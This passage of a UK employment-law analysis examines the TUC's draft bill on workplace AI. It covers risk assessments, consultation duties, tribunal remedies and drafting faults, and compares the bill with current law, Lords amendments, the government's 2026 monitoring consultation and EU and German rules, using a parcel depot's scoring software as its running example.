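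The copy of the register has a similar problem. The depot must give it to the representatives as part of the consultation, but does not have to add the software to the register until about 1 January. A copy given in September would be accurate but would not include the software under discussion. The representatives would lose little, since the other written information is much more detailed.

In the second year the representatives could miss something more important, the results that the second WAIRA must add. Section 198C lists only the twelve items in the first WAIRA. Representatives who work at the depot would still see the results, because section 15 requires the employer to share the whole WAIRA with its staff. A union official from outside the depot would have no separate right to them.

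### Taking a claim to a tribunal

If the depot skipped the WAIRA or direct consultation, or failed to keep the register, any worker, employee or jobseeker who was "personally affected" could complain to an employment tribunal. The employer would have to prove it had complied. A union could not bring this claim itself, so staff would have to bring it in their own names. Each side in a tribunal normally pays its own costs, as Allen and Masters note, so a worker who lost would not usually have to pay the employer's lawyers.

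The union could bring a claim if the depot failed to consult its representatives. Other elected representatives could claim for failures relating to them, and any affected employee could complain about a faulty election. In these cases the employer has a narrower burden of proof. Section 39 requires it to show that an election met the rules, that a representative had authority, or that special circumstances prevented full compliance, but not to disprove every allegation.

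The time limit for all these claims is six months. For direct consultation, the six months start the day after the employer's last date for complying. If the depot had to consult its staff by 1 September and did not, staff would have until 1 March to claim. The tribunal could allow longer if this was just and equitable, and it would have to consider how visible the failure was and whether anyone had tried to persuade the employer first. An employer that hid its software could therefore face a claim much later. Section 38 gives the tribunal no power to extend the time limit for data claims.

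A six-month time limit for claims was generous when the TUC published the bill, but it is now normal. The limit for most tribunal claims rose to six months less a day on 1 October 2026, according to *Employment tribunal time limits*, guidance from Acas, the conciliation service for employment disputes. *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a notice from CWU Eastern No5 Branch to members of the postal and telecoms union, gives the previous limit as three months and confirms that the change has taken effect.

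### What the tribunal could order

The remedies depend on the duty:

- **WAIRA, direct consultation and register:** the tribunal may make a declaration, award compensation, including for injury to feelings, and recommend steps to put things right.
- **Collective consultation:** the tribunal must make a declaration and may award compensation to affected employees. The union receives no money, and section 39 does not provide for recommendations.
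- **Union data:** the tribunal must make a recommendation. It cannot award the union compensation at this stage.

Under section 44, a tribunal that makes a recommendation must specify the steps and a deadline of up to 52 weeks, and may ask for progress reports. Allen and Masters suggest that it could tell an employer to retrain staff or set up a panel to review decisions. If the employer is to blame for not fully complying, the tribunal must award compensation.

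Sections 14 and 15 state that high-risk decision-making "shall not take place" without an assessment and direct consultation, but none of these remedies would let a tribunal enforce that ban directly by ordering the software to be switched off. The tribunal might recommend that the depot stop using software it could not explain. If the depot refused, it would have to pay compensation but could keep using the software.

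Whether this would deter anyone depends on the amounts, most of which the bill leaves blank. The bill also contradicts itself about the compensation due when an employer ignores a recommendation. Section 44 limits the award to a worker to "£xx", but section 20 uses the same limit as for the largest data protection fines, which is £17.5 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A small cap would let a large employer treat the award as a cost of using the software.

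The depot would have a stronger reason to consult if it expected to dismiss people because of their scores. Under section 33, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. Employees have this protection from their first day. The employer has to prove that its reliance was fair, and the tribunal must examine whether it carried out the WAIRA, direct consultation and certain other duties, which do not include collective consultation. The casual workers would not benefit, because only employees can claim unfair dismissal.

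### Drafting faults that could affect a claim

The most serious fault is in the provision on claims about collective consultation. The bill puts the duty to consult in section 198C and the election rules in section 198D, but this provision allows complaints about breaches of sections 198A and 198B, which are existing sections of the 1992 Act about redundancies connected with the transfer of a business. On a literal reading, the union would have no claim if the depot refused to consult it about the software. A tribunal would probably treat this as an obvious slip, but the depot's lawyers could argue otherwise. The bill adds to the confusion by giving three different sections the number 198D.

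Another wrong cross-reference in the bill affects employees who do not elect a representative. The employer has to give them the information in subsection (5) of section 198C, but that subsection only lists the topics for consultation. The description of the system, its logic and its data is in subsection (6), so these employees could receive little more than a list of topics.

Section 38 is also inconsistent about what a member can object to. Subsection (4) refers to an objection to the "collection" of data, but subsection (10) refers to one to the employer sharing it. The second makes more sense, since the depot will go on collecting scanner records even if the member objects.

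Parliamentary drafters could correct these mistakes quite easily, but they would need a policy decision on the timing of collective consultation. Section 198C requires it to "begin" at least a month before first use, while Allen and Masters write in their notes that it must "take place" by then. The notes would not be part of the law, so the depot could rely on section 198C and open talks on 1 September. Under the stricter version in the notes, it would have to finish talks by that date, and the union would then have a month to prepare its members for the software or organise against it.

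## Current law and the proposals made since 2024

British employers have no general duty to consult staff before they start using AI. The parcel depot's current obligations depend on which of several narrower duties apply to its scoring software. Managers could meet most of these duties without negotiating over how the software ranks people.

### What the depot must do today

The rules that deal most directly with automated decisions are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced:

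- Article 22A defines the decisions concerned. They have legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved in making them.
- Article 22B restricts these decisions further if they use special category data, such as data about health.
- Article 22C requires the employer to tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result.
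- Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations on matters such as what counts as meaningful human involvement.

These rights belong to individuals, and most of them help only after the software has made a decision. None of the four articles requires the depot to talk to a union.

The articles may not apply to the depot, because a supervisor approves every rota. A human is making the decision if she checks the scores, knows why people were absent and sometimes changes the result, but probably not if she approves 40 rotas in five minutes. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on workplace monitoring, accepts that a system can count as solely automated if human oversight is "token".

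If the depot's attendance records show who was off sick, they contain health data, and Article 22B would stop the software from using them to allocate shifts by itself unless the depot met some narrow conditions. One condition is explicit consent, which a casual worker who needs the shifts is hardly free to refuse.

Health and safety law comes closest to imposing a duty to consult about technology. Regulations from 1977 require employers to consult union safety representatives in good time about the health and safety consequences of new technology. Regulations from 1996 do much the same for employees without such a representative. The depot would therefore have to discuss whether the scores encourage people to skip breaks or lift badly, but under these rules it could decline to discuss whether the scores are fair.

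The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 cover more subjects, but staff usually have to invoke them. In an organisation with at least 50 employees, a request for formal information and consultation arrangements needs the support of at least 2% of employees, with a minimum of 15 people. If the depot is a separate company, 2% of its employees is only six, so the minimum of 15 would apply. Setting up the arrangements can take months, and the resulting agreement may not mention software. The UK government accepts that these existing duties do not generally cover the routine adoption of workplace technology.

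A recognised union can also ask an employer for information under section 181 of the 1992 Act if lacking that information would materially impede the union in collective bargaining. The employer need not disclose information about an individual who has not consented. Section 181 is the closest equivalent in current law to the bill's right to data, though it was not designed for checking an algorithm.

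The bill's most important addition is automatic consultation, which would not require anyone to collect signatures, show a danger to health or prove that a supervisor had not really reviewed a decision. Staff would see the workplace AI risk assessment (WAIRA), and they could ask for an explanation and a human review of a decision even if a human had approved it. Unions could request data without showing that they needed it for bargaining.

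### The attempt in the House of Lords

In July 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to put a shorter version of the WAIRA into the government's Employment Rights Bill. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives the text of his Amendment 111ZA. Employers would have had to assess an AI system before developing or implementing it if it might significantly affect any of the following:

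- the identification or exercise of rights
- recruitment
- access to work or its allocation
- pay or benefits
- contractual status or terms
- mental, physical or psychosocial health

The assessment had to document the system's purpose and functions, set up a process for monitoring its risks, and record the definitions, metrics and methods used. That is much less than the twelve items in the TUC's bill. Clement-Jones praised the TUC's work and spoke of the need to consult workers, but his amendment did not require consultation. It left disclosure and enforcement to guidance from the Fair Work Agency, a new enforcement body for employment rights.

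His amendment was better than the bill in one respect, because it would have required employers to review the assessment after any substantial change to the system or if unforeseen risks emerged, as well as every 12 months. Under the amendment, the depot could not have waited until August to assess keystroke logging that its supplier added in November.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, spoke to Amendments 168 to 176 in the same debate. Amendment 168 would have put principles from the previous government's 2023 AI white paper into law, and Amendment 169 would have required organisations that develop, deploy or use AI to have an "AI responsible officer". Amendment 170 concerned independent audits and records of the data and intellectual property used in AI. Amendment 171 would have required workers' informed consent before an employer's AI used their data. Amendment 174 proposed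 a review of AI in recruitment, and Holmes pointed out that no single regulator was responsible for this area.

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replying for the government, agreed that employers should use AI responsibly. She pointed to existing guidance on recruitment and a voluntary tool the government was developing to help businesses manage AI, and preferred to leave regulation to existing regulators. She made the good point that the imbalance of power at work often makes consent an inappropriate basis for using employees' data. She also promised a consultation that would cover how best to make surveillance technology "subject to consultation and negotiation" with unions or employee representatives.

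Clement-Jones complained that he had received much less than he expected, then withdrew his amendment without a vote. The Employment Rights Act, which Parliament passed that December, contains no duty to assess workplace AI or to appoint an officer responsible for it.

### The government's 2026 consultation

The consultation that Baroness Jones had promised ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026. The law firm Littler called it the first significant step towards delivering the government's commitments on workplace surveillance and discriminatory algorithms.

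By 2026 Labour's commitment to consultation on workplace surveillance had become less firm. Its Plan to Make Work Pay had promised that "at a minimum" employers would have to consult and negotiate over proposals to introduce surveillance technologies. In September 2025 the minister Lord Leong told Parliament that the government was still "committed" to this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). The 2026 consultation paper repeats the commitment in its foreword, but later describes "no intervention" as a legitimate outcome if the evidence does not show a clear problem.

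The paper covers "workplace monitoring technologies", meaning digital tools, with or without AI, that collect, track, analyse or make decisions from information about workers. To show that monitoring is growing, ministers cite a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, up from one in five employers in ICO research in 2023. But they acknowledge that other estimates range from 20% to 85%, probably in part because researchers define monitoring differently. The two surveys may not be comparable either, so they are weak evidence of how fast monitoring is spreading.

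Ministers set out three options and asked whether to combine them.

#### Option A: a statutory code

The Secretary of State would issue a code of practice under the 1992 Act, based on eight principles, including a clear purpose, worker engagement and human oversight. An employer could, for example, test a new system with a group of workers and adjust its thresholds before extending it to everyone.

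Breaking the code would not by itself give anyone a claim. If a worker won another claim, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could increase the compensation by up to 25%, for example from £8,000 to £10,000. This would do little for the depot's casual workers, who cannot claim unfair dismissal. One who lost shifts because of an inaccurate but non-discriminatory score might have no other claim, and so no compensation for the tribunal to increase.

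#### Option B: a duty to consult and negotiate

A new law would require employers to consult and negotiate with a recognised union, or with elected representatives where there is no union, before adopting monitoring technology. Employers would have to seek agreement but could go ahead without it.

Much of the detail of Option B is still undecided. In a lighter version, employers would provide information, let staff comment and record how they had taken the comments into account. A stronger version would specify what information employers must provide, set minimum consultation periods and require negotiation with a view to agreement. Ministers also asked whether the duty should apply only to high-risk tools, or only when enough workers request it. Option B would take longer than the other options because it needs primary legislation.

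#### Option C: guidance

The government would publish non-binding practical guidance, including case studies and checklists. It could update this quickly as software changes and use the experience to decide whether a law was needed later. Ministers concede that guidance may have little effect on the employers least interested in good practice.

### How the legislative option compares with the bill

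Option B is the only one that resembles the bill's consultation duties. The table compares the two.

| | Option B | The TUC's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Monitoring tools, with or without AI | AI systems that take or support high-risk decisions |
| Risk assessment | No new assessment; the DPIA rules continue | A WAIRA before use and at least every 12 months |
| Timing | "In good time"; ministers asked about limits of one, three or six months for completing the process | Direct consultation complete, and collective consultation begun, at least a month before first use |
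| Repeats | Possibly after significant changes | Every 12 months |
| People covered | Employees, and possibly other workers | Employees and workers directly; only employees through representatives |
| Union data | No separate right; information for the consultation, with contents undecided | Members' data used in AI decisions, on request |
| Penalties and remedies | Undecided; possibly financial awards or suspension of the technology | Declarations, recommendations and compensation, with most maximums left blank |

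The depot's software would count under both the bill and Option B, but some systems would count under only one. Only Option B would cover a firm that tracked company cars by GPS without any AI. Probably only the bill would cover the supermarket that sets shift times from footfall, because its system uses no information about individual staff. Option B would probably also miss a tool that sorts job applications, since the government's definition concerns workers. That is a large gap, because many of the problems found so far have been in recruitment.

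The lack of a new risk assessment may matter more. Under the bill, the depot's union would start with the WAIRA's contents. Under Option B, it might receive something similar or only a supplier's brochure, depending on what information Parliament required. Making employers hand over the full DPIA would be an easy way to narrow this difference.

Option B could be stronger than the bill in other ways. Ministers suggest that remedies could deal with procedure and leave employers free to adopt the technology, but they also asked whether employers should have to suspend it until they have consulted properly. The bill does not give tribunals the power to order a suspension. Ministers asked too whether employers should need agreement before proceeding in specified high-risk cases, which would amount to a veto. If they extended the duty to other workers, the depot's 80 casual staff could gain the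 collective consultation that the bill denies them.

### What unions and employers want

The TUC welcomed the consultation in *Make Work Pay*, its response of 28 September 2026, and reminded ministers of the wording of their promise. It argued that employers routinely introduce monitoring without negotiation, which damages trust and wastes workers' knowledge of their jobs. Its evidence included a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The sample is large, but it comes from one union's members, and the survey is six years old.

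The Communication Workers Union (CWU) strongly supports Option B, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). The union would accept a statutory code only as a supplement and considers guidance alone insufficient. It wants employers to consult before finalising procurement or deployment decisions, and to share data protection impact assessments, equality assessments and details of automated decisions.

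The CWU's timing is better than the bill's, because by 1 September the depot would probably have signed its contract, and managers who have already paid for software are unlikely to abandon it over a staff meeting. The union also goes further than the bill by asking for workers to have "ownership interests" in data about them and to share in productivity gains, through better pay or shorter hours. It accepts that monitoring can help with safety, training and fraud prevention, but believes its members rarely see these benefits.

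Other unions seem to share the general aim. The TUC's 2026 Congress unanimously passed a motion on AI and worker voice, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). In Wales, a TUC Cymru study found that employers often exclude workers from discussions about introducing AI, as Shipton reported in *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces* (2026). The study grew out of a workshop with 20 union representatives, so it helps describe the problem but cannot show how common it is.

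The consultation paper sets out the main objections employers might have to Option B. Small firms may have no HR department to run a negotiation, and consultation could delay useful technology. A broad definition would catch trivial tools, while a narrow one would encourage employers to stay just outside it. Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), lawyers at Morrison Foerster, consider in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* whether the proposals would bring clarity or just add complexity.

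The most persuasive objection is that redundancy consultation deals with a single event, whereas employers often introduce monitoring gradually, through pilots, new features and wider use. If the depot's supplier changed the software every month, a duty to consult on every change would be unworkable. Limiting repeat consultation to significant changes would help, but someone would have to decide whether counting toilet breaks in the score was "significant". The bill's annual cycle is easier to administer, but employers could evade it much more easily between consultations.

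The CWU wrote on 30 October that ministers had yet to indicate which option they preferred, and it expected businesses to oppose Option B. The choice still appears to be open, as the trade publication Compliance Week ran *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) on 3 December. In *Workplace surveillance technologies*, the law firm Osborne Clarke advises employers to check in the meantime that their existing systems comply with current law and ICO guidance.

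### Whether consultation improves outcomes

The theory is plausible because workers at the depot know which scanners people share, and managers may not. A conversation in August could therefore prevent months of wrong scores. Acas says the benefits of consultation include finding problems earlier, reaching better solutions and reducing staff turnover.

The government's paper cites Gallup research that does not test this theory. Business units in the top half for employee engagement had more than double the bottom half's chance of success across 11 measures, and the top 1% had nearly five times the success rate of the bottom 1%. But these figures concern engagement rather than consultation, and an employer can have enthusiastic staff without consulting them, or consult them and ignore what they say. Success may also make staff more engaged, so the link between engagement and performance does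 not show which causes the other.

Better evidence comes from Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers representation on the boards of firms with at least 150 employees. The economists Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer compared changes in firms the law covered with changes in firms it did not. They found no effect on how many workers chose to leave, and at most small improvements in job security, health, wages and how workers rated their jobs. Productivity and firm survival rose slightly. A 2008 extension of shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects.

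This design is much stronger than a comparison of happy and unhappy business units, but board seats differ from talks about a particular piece of software, and Finnish workers already had strong unions. The study gives some reason to doubt that consultation would seriously harm businesses, but no reason to expect a large boost to productivity. The case for Option B or the bill therefore has to rest mainly on fairness and on catching specific mistakes.

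### The EU and Germany

EU law gives workers a right to information, and German law goes much further. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but does not itself require consultation. The Act as passed applied this duty from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for employment systems to December 2027 at the latest. In Germany, if employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. An employer with a works council therefore cannot start scoring workers just because it has listened to their objections, but an employer without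 one does not need this agreement.
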